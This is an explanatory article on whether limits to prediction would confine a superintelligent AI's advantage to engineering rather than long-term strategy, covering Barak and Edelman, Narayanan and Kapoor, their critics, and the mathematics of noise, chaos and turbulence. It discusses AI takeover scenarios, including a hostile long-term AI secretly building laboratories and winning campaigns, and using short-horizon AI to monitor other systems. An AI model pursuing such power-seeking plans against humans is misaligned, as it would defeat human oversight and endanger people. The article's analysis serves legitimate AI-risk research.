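# Would superintelligent AI dominate strategy, or only engineering? The limits of prediction and what they imply

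## What is the dispute about?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the researchers who fear such a system expect it to out-plan humanity much as a chess engine out-plans a grandmaster, by seeing the consequences of its actions further ahead. They think it would therefore win a long contest over markets, politics or territory. Other researchers argue that the world is too unpredictable for anyone, however intelligent, to plan years ahead much better than capable humans already do. On this view, a superintelligent AI's main advantage would be in engineering, programming and those parts of science where people can check a result soon after the AI delivers it.

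Two essays argue for such a limit. In November 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that the advantage of greater intelligence shrinks as plans reach further into the future. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued that in some important fields, including forecasting, trained humans already perform about as well as anyone could.

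The idea predates both essays. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence observed that people who forecast time series soon reach a point where uncertainty dominates and more computing power does not help. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper drafted later that year, quoted him and replied, as opponents still do, that prediction may well have limits but humans are not necessarily near them.

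### The terms

The prediction horizon of a forecast is how far ahead it reaches. A forecast made on Monday of Tuesday's rain has a horizon of one day. In a stricter sense, the prediction horizon is the point beyond which no forecast beats the baseline. A baseline is a simple forecast, such as the long-run average or "no change", against which researchers measure skill. For rain on a given date next year, the baseline is how often it has rained on that date in the past. A forecaster who cannot beat that baseline has shown no skill.

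The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that occurred scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while one who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Barak and Edelman sort work by how soon people can judge the result. An engineering-type task is one whose result people can check soon after finishing it. Their examples include designing a bridge that carries a given amount of traffic at the lowest cost, writing software that meets a list of requirements, and picking a mix of stocks to maximize next week's return. A strategic decision is one whose value depends on events and other agents over months or years, so nobody can check it beforehand. Strategic decisions include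 plans to maximize a company's market value over the next decade or a country's GDP over a generation.

The line between engineering and strategy is not always obvious. A bridge has to stand for decades, but Barak and Edelman count its design as a short-term task because engineers have standard ways to test load-bearing before anyone builds it. In a comment under the essay, a reader objected that scientists and programmers make long-term plans too, citing Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Nobody could be sure the programme was useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The objection is partly right. Experts could check Perelman's proof without waiting for later events, so proving the theorem was an engineering-type task despite the years it took, but Hamilton made a strategic decision when he chose that line of research.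 Most occupations contain both kinds of work, so the distinction fits tasks better than jobs.

The same test separates short-term AI from long-term AI. Short-term AI pursues only goals that people can evaluate soon, though it may still act in the world, for example by driving a car or executing trades. Long-term AI makes and pursues its own plans over years and among many agents. Barak and Edelman suggest that a long-term AI trying to take over the world might have to found many companies to raise money, win political campaigns in several countries, and build laboratories that nobody detects. They say an agent has a goal if pursuit of that goal is the simplest explanation of what it has done, so they can identify a system's goals without looking inside it.

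### Barak and Edelman's argument

Their reasoning starts from the fact that uncertainty in any complex situation grows with the forecast horizon. A sophisticated forecast beats a simple one by a wide margin at short horizons, but the margin shrinks as the horizon lengthens, until the sophisticated forecast's error levels off at that of the simple one. Barak and Edelman call such systems "chaotic", meaning that small differences in the starting state grow until forecasts fail, though they do not insist on the formal definition. For systems that do meet that definition, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, also infers from the limit on prediction that intelligence has diminishing returns.

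The next step in the argument is that a longer horizon increases the amount of skill a forecaster can use, but only up to a point. More distant events depend on more things, so predicting them takes more skill and more data. Once the horizon is so long that forecasts do no better than the baseline, the forecaster can use only enough skill to apply a simple rule. For example, someone who wants to know whether it will rain on a particular day next year can look up the average, and a supercomputer could do little better.

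Barak and Edelman state the result as their Claim 1: "There are diminishing returns to information-processing skills with longer horizons." Greater cognitive ability therefore helps most in a middle range of horizons, which they call the "sweet spot". They support this with advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting. He tells forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can settle and questions that no model can help with, and to spend their effort on the ones in between.

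They then move from forecasts to occupations. They argue that engineers, lawyers and doctors mostly make decisions within the middle range, while chief executives and politicians make decisions well beyond it. An AI engineer may therefore far outperform a human engineer, at least one without AI tools, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, or none. They support this with Swedish data on leaders' cognitive test scores and a thought experiment that compares an AI chief executive with an AI that only advises a human chief executive.

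This is the largest inference in the argument, and it assumes that a leader's success depends mainly on long-range prediction, which evidence about forecasting alone cannot establish. A chief executive's ten-year record reflects some long-range bets, but also thousands of smaller decisions about people, prices and products, many of which bring feedback within weeks. If most of a leader's success comes from these smaller decisions, the limit on long-range prediction restricts an AI leader much less than Barak and Edelman suppose. Their claim is also one of degree, since diminishing returns can stay above zero for a long time, and they do not estimate how large the remaining advantage would be.

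Another part of the argument concerns how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good outcomes. If the reward comes only after a long series of actions, and each action might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the series. With a 1% risk at each action, a system gets through 100 actions about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 tries. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, could get around this partly because a game allows the player to return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do with a company or a country. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. They expected this training to produce long-term goals only where those goals help the system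 meet its short-term objective.

Barak has since credited AI with more planning ability than it showed in 2022. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on his blog Windows on Theory, he discusses an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning was 125 pages long, and he concludes that this is a model "that can conceive and execute long-term plans". The example shows that AI can sustain a long chain of reasoning. It does not bear directly on Claim 1, because other people can check a mathematical refutation, and no rival or accident can change the answer while the model works.

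### Why it matters to them

Barak and Edelman argued against what they call the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals at odds with human interests and become powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed several "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop, including hacking, technology research and strategizing. Barak and Edelman largely accept that AI will excel at hacking and research, but they dispute the claim about strategizing, the ability to make long-term plans.

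They expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking, marketing, visual design and at least parts of scientific discovery. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a system far superior to all of today's humans across many fields, and that successful long-term AI is possible. They present their conclusions as more likely true than false. They regard the harm that people might do with AI as real but set it aside.

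The remaining dispute is over whether such a system would win. According to Barak and Edelman, the loss-of-control scenario requires two hypotheses. The first is that "There will exist a powerful AI that has long-term goals." The second, which is considerably stronger, is that "In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful." They mean that a country or company that used only AI with short-term goals would be at a severe disadvantage against one that used AI with long-term goals.

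They argue that the stronger hypothesis is necessary because a hostile long-term AI would face people who have short-term AI of their own to write and secure their software, analyse their data and watch for intruders. An AI that could easily defeat unaided humans might still fail against these people. If both sides have comparable engineering, the long-term AI's extra advantage is its ability to plan, and Claim 1 implies that this ability would help little at the horizons where it would be needed. Barak and Edelman add that developers may be able to extract the useful short-term parts of a long-term system and give them to humans, which would narrow the gap further.

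The practical conclusion is that safety researchers should give more attention to building AI systems that are as powerful as those with long-term goals but work only over short horizons. People could use these systems to monitor other AI and to harden computers against attack. The usual alternative is to assume that AI will have long-term goals and try to align those goals with human values.

In his 2026 essay, Barak still considers a gradual AI takeover unlikely, though he does not rule it out. He also writes that in a contest between an attacker and a defender, a player with a significant intelligence advantage could predict the other's strategy, apart from any random choices, and could have moves the other does not know about. This fits poorly with the earlier argument. His answer is to make sure that well-meaning actors have more computing power than bad ones, which relies much more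 on the balance of resources between the two sides than on the unpredictability of the world.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think "intelligence" is a poor guide to what AI will do, and prefer to ask about power, the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, humans have always gained power through tools, and AI is one more tool. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

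Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept chess as a counterexample, even though a human partner adds almost nothing to a modern engine. They argue that machines win at chess because it rewards fast sequential calculation, which few real tasks do. Many other areas, they write, have a high "irreducible error", which they define as unavoidable error due to the inherent randomness of the phenomenon. For example, nobody can do better than give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, so the best Brier score anyone can expect over many tosses is 0.25, and a superintelligence could not improve on it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that human performance in these areas is already close to the limit set by irreducible error.

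Narayanan and Kapoor then predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The forecasting prediction is bolder than anything in Barak and Edelman, because it allows the humans only simple tools and does not depend on a long horizon. It is also somewhat loose, since Narayanan and Kapoor admit they are unsure how much allowance to make for small human failings such as poor calibration, where events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen more or less often than that. Their discussion of arms races leaves out military AI, so they offer no direct view on whether a better forecaster would win a war.

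If superintelligent AI would dominate engineering but not strategy, controlling it would be much easier, because the people in charge would never face a system that could predict much further ahead than they can or talk them into anything.

If an AI clearly beat the best human teams on questions about the next three months, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction would be wrong, but Barak and Edelman could accept the result. Three months may well fall inside the sweet spot, and only a large AI advantage on questions about years ahead would count against Claim 1. So far there has been no such clear win. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, judged the best AI systems to be roughly level with superforecasters, people whose records place them among the most accurate forecasters of world events.

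The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls the forecasting prediction a great test case. He argues that if AI levels off near the best humans, there may be something special about the human level in other skills too, and if it keeps improving, people should expect the same elsewhere. Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, disagrees about what the test would show. He expects AI to become only slightly better than humans at forecasting, at least in the next few years, and wildly better at most other things. He considers a ceiling on forecasting about as informative as a ceiling on skill at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. The dispute therefore involves two separate questions: how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters, and how much winning depends on forecasting.

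Critics dispute both where the limit on prediction lies and whether it would keep AI from dominating strategy. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level", though it grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example. Others argue that even a small edge in prediction could be decisive in a war or a market, or that an AI could win without predicting far ahead, by using skills such as hacking that Barak and Edelman themselves expect it to master.

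## Why can no forecaster remove all error?

Both sides of the dispute accept that some forecast error is irreducible, but disagree about how much. Forecasts fail for several reasons, and greater intelligence helps with some far more than others.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a forecaster must predict teenagers' average school grades from their families' answers to a survey. Teenagers with identical answers will still get different grades. The best forecast for all of them is the mean of their grades, because no other number gives a smaller mean squared error. Statisticians call the spread around that mean "noise".

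In practice the forecaster does not know the true average and has to estimate it from past cases, which adds bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the true average and the forecast that the method would give, on average, if the forecaster repeated the training on many fresh samples. Variance measures how much the forecasts would scatter from one sample to the next. A straight line has bias if the real relationship is curved, however many cases the forecaster collects. A very flexible curve has little bias, but with only 20 cases to learn from it has high variance. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), a thesis on machine learning, sets out the standard theorem, due to Geman and colleagues:

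expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

The parts of the error simply add up because the luck in a new case is independent of the luck in the training sample. A perfect model has no bias or variance, so its only error is the noise, which no one with the same information can reduce.

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no questions scored with the Brier score. If an event has probability p given the available information, and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². When p is 70%, someone who says 80% can expect 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster can expect 0.21, so in this case superhuman judgement would improve the expected score by only 0.01.

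But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an event has a 90% chance in one situation and a 50% chance in another, and the two situations are equally common. The overall chance is 70%, and a perfect forecaster who can't tell which situation holds has an expected score of 0.21. If a new poll reveals the situation, the expected score falls to 0.17. Less information raises the score. With no information, the noise equals the variance of the whole population, as *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) points out, and the best forecast is the long-run average, a common baseline.

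Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that claims about irreducible error are "entirely conditional on information sets". They separate aleatoric error, which comes from inherent randomness, from epistemic error, which comes from missing knowledge and which better measurement or models could remove. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* notes that a coin toss, the kind of example Narayanan and Kapoor use, may be pure chance to a person but not to a robot that watches the coin with a high-speed camera.

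Narayanan and Kapoor claim that trained humans are already close to the limit in fields such as political forecasting. They mean a limit set by inherent randomness, so they need to show more than that good forecasters have stopped improving with the information they now have. The limit is also hard to locate. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly, because nobody has the best possible forecaster to compare with. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty in machine learning, adds that a model which learns the noise level from its own errors will count some of its bias as noise and so overestimate the irreducible error.

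A study of American families shows how noise arises. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers tried to predict teenagers' grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey responses collected between birth and age 9. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average and 1 means perfect, the best model scored 0.19. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. The best model predicted that a boy they call Charles would have a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved his lessons to the basement, where he often played video games. No analysis of data from before his tenth birthday could have revealed this.

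Some of the other causes could have been measured, but the survey missed them or recorded them too coarsely. A better survey could reduce that part of the noise, although the interviews did not reveal any small set of extra questions that would have helped much. We also can't tell from the interviews how much of the remaining error was noise. There were only 2,121 training cases and about six times as many survey responses per child, so bias and variance may also have been large.

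### Chaos

Some systems are unpredictable even though they follow exact laws with no randomness. In a system that is chaotic in the strict sense, small errors grow exponentially. Let δ be the initial error, meaning the error in measuring the starting state, and let λ be the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t the error is roughly δe^(λt). The forecast fails at the time T when this reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

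T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, extra precision extends the horizon very little. If errors double every day, halving the initial error adds one day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, and a million times more precisely about twenty. The same formula applies to a forecaster with a perfect model and unlimited computing power, because λ is a property of the system and δ depends on the instruments.

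Jeffrey Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, analyzed an idealized pinball table. The table has no slope or friction, and the ball bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is at least 5 cm.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d as it approaches a disk. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes it where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R. The reflection doubles this, so the ball's direction is then off by at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the ball is off by at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d with these measurements. Every bounce therefore multiplies the error at least fivefold. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have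 hit a disk in the centre might miss it.

The horizon formula gives the same answer, with λ equal to ln 5 per bounce. It also shows that much greater precision extends the prediction only slightly. A player who can place the ball to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces. Placing it to within an atom's width, which is ten million times more precise, adds only ten more.

Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more finely than an atom's width. This looks wrong for something as heavy as a steel ball. For a ball of about 80 grams, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit nearer 10⁻¹⁷ m, although the jiggling of atoms in the ball and the disks would limit precision long before that. The correction hardly affects his conclusion, since it would raise the number of predictable bounces only from 12 to about 22.

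Within its assumptions, the calculation proves that nobody can predict the ball's path for long. Several LessWrong commenters pointed out that it does not prove a limit on how well anyone can play. Heninger himself notes that professionals score by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. Steering a chaotic system can also be much easier than predicting it.

Chaos also leaves some things predictable. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson, also writing for AI Impacts, note that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system, such as its averages, even after losing track of its exact state. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. But in more complicated chaotic systems, the statistics also change unpredictably.

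### Flows with many scales

Under the horizon formula, a forecaster can still see a little further by measuring much more precisely. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) proposed that in some fluids even this is impossible. He argued that, within a fixed time, two almost identical states of such a fluid would become as different as two states picked at random. That time, he wrote, "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

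He reasoned that small motions become unpredictable faster than large ones. Errors in the position of a large storm take about three days to double. Errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies within the clouds double faster still. Each of these motions disturbs the next larger one, so an error in the eddies spreads to the clouds and eventually spoils the forecast of the storm.

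*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air within each box as uniform. Suppose the model can predict storms seven days ahead, and forecasters then use a bigger computer to halve the width of the boxes. If each halving adds smaller motions whose errors grow twice as fast, the first halving extends the forecast by only 3.5 days, the second by 1.75 days, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings would give a horizon of only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

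*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) gives the same argument using the standard theory of turbulence, in which an eddy half as wide takes about 63% as long to turn over. The turnover times of ever smaller eddies add up to about 2.7 times that of the largest. The paper also explains that the ordinary horizon formula is of little use for the weather because it applies only while errors are smaller than the smallest eddies, and no conceivable model of the atmosphere could represent motions that small.

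Lorenz's limit is therefore much stricter than that of ordinary chaos, where a small enough initial error would in principle allow a forecast of any length, as *Beyond chaos* (2025) stresses. It is also less certain. Palmer writes that "No one knows" whether it follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how real fluids move. One objection to Lorenz's model is that he combined equations for a two-dimensional fluid with an energy pattern that doesn't belong to them. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* sets out to answer this objection. In its corrected version of the model, some flows have a finite horizon and others do not, depending on how much of their energy is in the small eddies.

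The best evidence for the limit comes from simulations of simplified fluids. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, simulated a model that represents the motion at each scale with a single number. Their runs started from the same state and differed only in the tiny random disturbances that molecules cause, yet the largest motions became unpredictable. For typical air near the ground, the results imply that an eddy 10 cm wide becomes unpredictable in about two seconds and one a kilometre wide in about 17 minutes. The team could not run the full equations, because the best simulations reach turbulence hundreds of thousands of times weaker than the atmosphere's. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (July 2025) reported that nobody had yet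 tested the effect in the full three-dimensional equations, even in simulation.

Lorenz's limit may not be what holds back most forecasts today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that errors in the large-scale starting conditions dominated. Better observations could reduce those errors, so forecasts may still improve before they reach Lorenz's limit. How far ahead forecasters can predict the weather is an empirical question.

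### Too many variables

Forecasters also have to learn how a system behaves, and this becomes much harder as the number of relevant variables grows. Suppose an outcome depends on several yes-or-no facts, and the forecaster knows nothing about how they combine. Every combination could lead to a different result, so the forecaster needs to see at least one example of each. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 100 have about 10³⁰. If the variables are continuous and the forecaster divides each into ten ranges, one variable requires 10 examples and ten variables require 10 billion. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

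Eleven yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible sets of answers, nearly one for each training case in the Fragile Families Challenge, and the researchers had thousands of questions. Adding a question can only reduce the noise, because it gives the forecaster more information, but it can increase the variance, because it leaves fewer comparable cases to learn from.

The curse is a proven limit for a general function, meaning one with no regularity that the forecaster knows about. Intelligence doesn't help there, because the examples seen carry no information about the missing combinations. But the world usually has more structure than that. If each of the 100 facts adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the forecaster only has to learn 101 numbers (one for each fact and a starting value). Often only a few variables matter much, or each part of a system interacts mainly with its neighbours. Programs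 can learn to recognize a cat in a photograph with a million pixels because real photographs have a lot of structure.

Finding such structure is a main use of intelligence, so this limit leaves a superintelligence more room to outdo humans than noise or chaos does. But history offers few examples to check a guess against. The United States had held only 60 presidential elections by 2024, and many theories can fit 60 results.

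### Other agents

People, unlike storms, react to forecasts. Suppose a government calls an early election if a public forecast puts the probability of one below 50%, and otherwise doesn't. Whatever probability the forecaster announces, the Brier score is at least 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. Intelligence can't help, because any probability the forecaster announces will be inaccurate.

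Few people are so contrary. If the true chance of an event changes only gradually as the announced chance changes, at least one forecast will remain correct after everyone has heard it, and a clever forecaster could look for it. A forecaster can also keep the prediction secret, as an AI system planning its own strategy presumably would. The system would still affect events when it acted on the prediction, for example by moving the price of a stock it was buying.

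An opponent can also defeat prediction by acting at random. If someone plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and the other player can't observe how they choose, every strategy against them wins a third of the rounds on average. This is a theorem, and it holds however intelligent the other player is. The result applies only to people who really do randomize, which most find hard to do unaided, and only while their choice stays hidden. The same LessWrong commenter who mentioned the coin-watching robot points to a laboratory that built a robot hand with a high-speed camera. It wins at rock-paper-scissors without predicting anything, by seeing the opponent's move and responding in time.

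### How much of this applies to societies?

The split into noise, bias and variance also applies to elections and markets, but it doesn't show how large the noise is. The results on chaos are more specific, but they depend on equations that nobody has for a society. Without them, there is no λ to put into the horizon formula, so calling politics chaotic is only an analogy.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence for chaos at every level from molecules to societies. Experiments have found chaos in single nerve cells and in small networks of them. The evidence for whole brains is ambiguous, except during epileptic seizures, when recordings of electrical activity are clearly chaotic. Among social systems, the clearest case is traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid. Some researchers report chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical, since so many things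 affect a market that it is hard to tell chaos from noise. Traders would also exploit any pattern they found, which would make it disappear.

AI Impacts concludes from the work on nerve cells that nobody could predict a brain's activity completely for more than about a second. But chaos at one level need not spread to the next. Nobody can say which of a commuter's neurons will fire a minute from now, but we can easily predict that she will go to work on Monday. If small disturbances average out in this way, a society could be quite predictable even though the activity of individual brains is not.

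Proving that a society was chaotic would not establish how far ahead anyone could predict it. Lorenz (1975) made this point about the atmosphere. In theory, weather forecasts must eventually fail, but the theory doesn't establish how soon. For politics or business, the limit could be a month or thirty years, and only the record of past forecasts can narrow that range.

AI Impacts takes these limits more seriously than most writers on AI risk, but does not accept everything that Barak and Edelman infer from them. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system may itself take great skill, so the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall at long horizons. Instead, the benefit of each further increase in intelligence falls. The article therefore expects a superintelligence's advantage to be smaller than many people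 assume, but finds no reason to think it would be close to zero.

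## Does a limit on prediction limit the advantage of the better predictor?

Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, but one forecaster may be able to predict it further ahead than another. Barak and Edelman argue that because the far future is unpredictable, greater ability gives little advantage in planning for it. A small calculation shows that this conclusion depends on how far ahead each side can predict.

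### Two forecasters

Suppose two rivals forecast the same chaotic system. Their errors grow as e^(0.5t), with t in days, so they double about every 1.4 days. Errors stop growing at 1, where a forecast is no better than the baseline. The weaker forecaster starts with an error of 0.01 and the stronger with 0.0001. By the horizon formula, the weaker one's error reaches 1 after 9.2 days and the stronger one's after 18.4.

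| Day | Weaker forecaster's error | Stronger forecaster's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 9.2 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 18.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the first day both forecasts are nearly perfect, so the stronger forecaster's extra precision hardly matters. The gap in accuracy then grows almost as large as possible. It stays above one half from about day 8 to day 17 and closes by day 18.4.

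The model therefore has a sweet spot, as Barak and Edelman expect, but it begins roughly where the weaker party's forecasts fail. On day 14 the weaker forecaster would find the system unpredictable and might conclude that skill no longer matters, although the stronger forecaster's error is still only 0.11. People who observe that no human can plan ten years ahead may be in the same position. Their observation is consistent with a superintelligence having no advantage at ten years, but also with its advantage being greatest then.

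The same arithmetic works for any difference in precision. If the stronger forecaster's starting error is k times smaller, its forecasts stay useful for a further ln(k)/λ after the weaker one's fail, and the gap peaks at 1 − 1/k. A forecaster that is twice as precise gets an extra 1.4 days and a peak gap of 0.5, while one that is a hundred times as precise gets an extra 9.2 days and a peak gap of 0.99.

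The calculation works the same way for any unit of time. If errors doubled every 1.4 years, the weaker forecaster could predict nine years ahead and the stronger one eighteen, which would cover most corporate strategies. AI Impacts makes a related criticism of Barak and Edelman, that a "time horizon" should take account of how chaotic or complex the system is. Ten years is well within the range of forecasts for planetary orbits but far beyond it for the weather. Since nobody can measure λ for a society, we can't use the model to tell whether a ten-year plan falls within the stronger forecaster's range.

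The window could also be much narrower than the model suggests. In the kind of flow Lorenz described, extra precision eventually stops helping. In Palmer's example, no one could ever extend a seven-day forecast beyond fourteen days, so even a perfect forecaster would have a window of only seven days.

The hundredfold difference in precision is also just an assumption. Two forecasters with the same instruments and perfect models of the system start with the same error, even if one is much cleverer. To gain an advantage, a superintelligence would have to collect better data, extract more from the data both sides have, or understand the system better. There may be more room to improve understanding in politics and business, where nobody has reliable equations, than in meteorology.

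### Systems that keep growing

In a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, the AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy objected that they had misapplied chaos theory. The results they rely on concern systems that stay within bounds (mathematically, systems with a compact state space). The temperature in Paris, for example, always stays within a certain range, so as the horizon lengthens, the best forecast approaches the same long-run distribution and today's weather no longer helps. Kosoy argued that wealth and technology are different because, although they must have physical limits, humanity is nowhere near them, and both have kept growing over long periods without settling down. She thinks this leaves ample room for an AI to out-plan people.

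When growth compounds, a small advantage can matter more over time even as forecasts get worse. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and each one's annual growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but one grows two points a year faster on average. After one year, a good forecast of either company's size is typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the faster-growing company has a 53% chance of being larger. After 25 years, the typical error is a factor of 2.7 and the chance is 64%. After a century, the error is a factor of 7.4 and the chance is 76%. In a bounded system such as the weather, the effects of an early advantage would fade.

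The faster company's two extra points could come entirely from better products and prices, so the example doesn't prove that it plans further ahead. Barak and Edelman would count improving products and prices as short-term work and expect people to do it with AI's help.

Barak replied that one can split such a system into a trend and a chaotic remainder. He argued that a fairly simple rule captures the trend about as well as anything could, and that over the long run the remainder is just noise. He added that complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise than simple ones, and referred to theorems in the analysis of Boolean functions, the mathematical study of rules that turn many yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer.

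Suppose each input is equally likely to be yes or no, and the forecaster has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. A rule that copies a single input is right 90% of the time. A rule that depends on whether the number of yeses among ten inputs is odd is right only 55% of the time, because each mistake flips the answer. With fifty inputs, that rule is practically no better than tossing a coin. Barak and Edelman's "three-dimensional chess", a long plan in which every move depends on the response to the one before, is fragile in much the same way.

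But a rule can use a lot of information without being highly sensitive to noise. A majority vote among thousands of inputs with the same error rate, for example, still gives the right answer about 80% of the time. Sensitivity to noise is therefore a good reason to doubt elaborate chains of moves and countermoves, but a much weaker reason to doubt an AI that weighs far more evidence than a person could read.

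Kosoy told Barak that his claim seemed suspect unless he could make it more rigorous. She also pointed out that processes in the world run at many speeds, and that the state of each fast process influences the slower ones. A planner can therefore start with the slow processes and work back to the fast ones. A railway company, for example, can choose a route that will last a century, then decide where to put the stations, then write the timetable, without predicting which trains will be late.

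Barak did not answer this point directly, but he described something similar elsewhere in the comments. He expected a self-driving car to get from New York to Los Angeles by splitting the trip into many small tasks, and thought that any AI that operates for long periods would consist of pieces that make visible progress in the short term. So both of them think long plans can be divided into short ones, but they disagree about whether the slow decisions at the top require more than a simple rule.

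Kosoy's argument shows that some long-range planning is possible in a chaotic world, but people already do some, such as planning railways. A superintelligence could do it much better only if there were slow regularities that people have not noticed or do not use well.

### How much skill does a distant forecast take?

One commenter under Barak and Edelman's essay made the same objection as AI Impacts, that the ability needed for the best possible forecast does not have to fall at long horizons. The commenter thought that it usually keeps rising, but that the benefit of additional intelligence peaks at medium horizons. Two forecasters of different ability both do well at short horizons, and at long ones even the best possible forecast is so poor that their accuracy can't differ much.

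In the two-forecaster model, the gap between the forecasters peaks and then closes, but the precision needed for a useful forecast keeps rising, a hundredfold for every 9.2 days.

Another commenter mentioned that astronomers can predict that the sun will last another seven or eight billion years. Anybody can look that number up now, but only because other people did the difficult work first. In 1862 Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, doubted that the sun could keep the earth habitable for many millions of years longer, because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion.

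If Barak and Edelman are right about how much ability it takes to reach the limit of prediction, a person with a rule of thumb already reaches it on distant questions, and a superintelligence would have no advantage there. If the first commenter is right, the person falls short of the limit, but the limit still caps a superintelligence's advantage. For example, if the best possible Brier score on some set of ten-year questions is 0.24, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, even a superintelligence could improve on that baseline by at most 0.01.

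A forecaster can expect a score of 0.24 from correctly identifying the likelier answer to every question when that answer has a 60% chance, so the edge is larger than it sounds. Whether it matters depends on the contest, since being one step ahead of an opponent may be enough.

### Would the argument also apply to humans and animals?

The commenter who mentioned the sun also complained that the essay's argument proves too much, because it suggests that differences in long-term planning ability never matter much. The essay argues that planning requires prediction, much of the world is chaotic, and greater intelligence therefore gives little advantage in planning. None of these steps is specific to AI, so the same reasoning would apply to humans and chimpanzees. Both species live with the same weather, and errors in predicting it grow at the same rate for both. Yet humans plant crops in spring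 to eat in winter, and they decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. The conclusion is false in this case, so the argument needs another premise.

Barak and Edelman offer a reason to treat humans differently. In computing, a machine above a fairly low threshold of complexity is universal, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. Beyond that threshold, a machine's resources limit it more than its design does. They suggest humans crossed a similar threshold and that, with language, printing and the internet, large groups can now achieve far more than any individual. They do not expect AI to cross a second such threshold. Barak admitted in the comments that he could not rule out that an IQ of 1,000 would help a chief executive in ways that an IQ of 140 does not, but saw no evidence for it.

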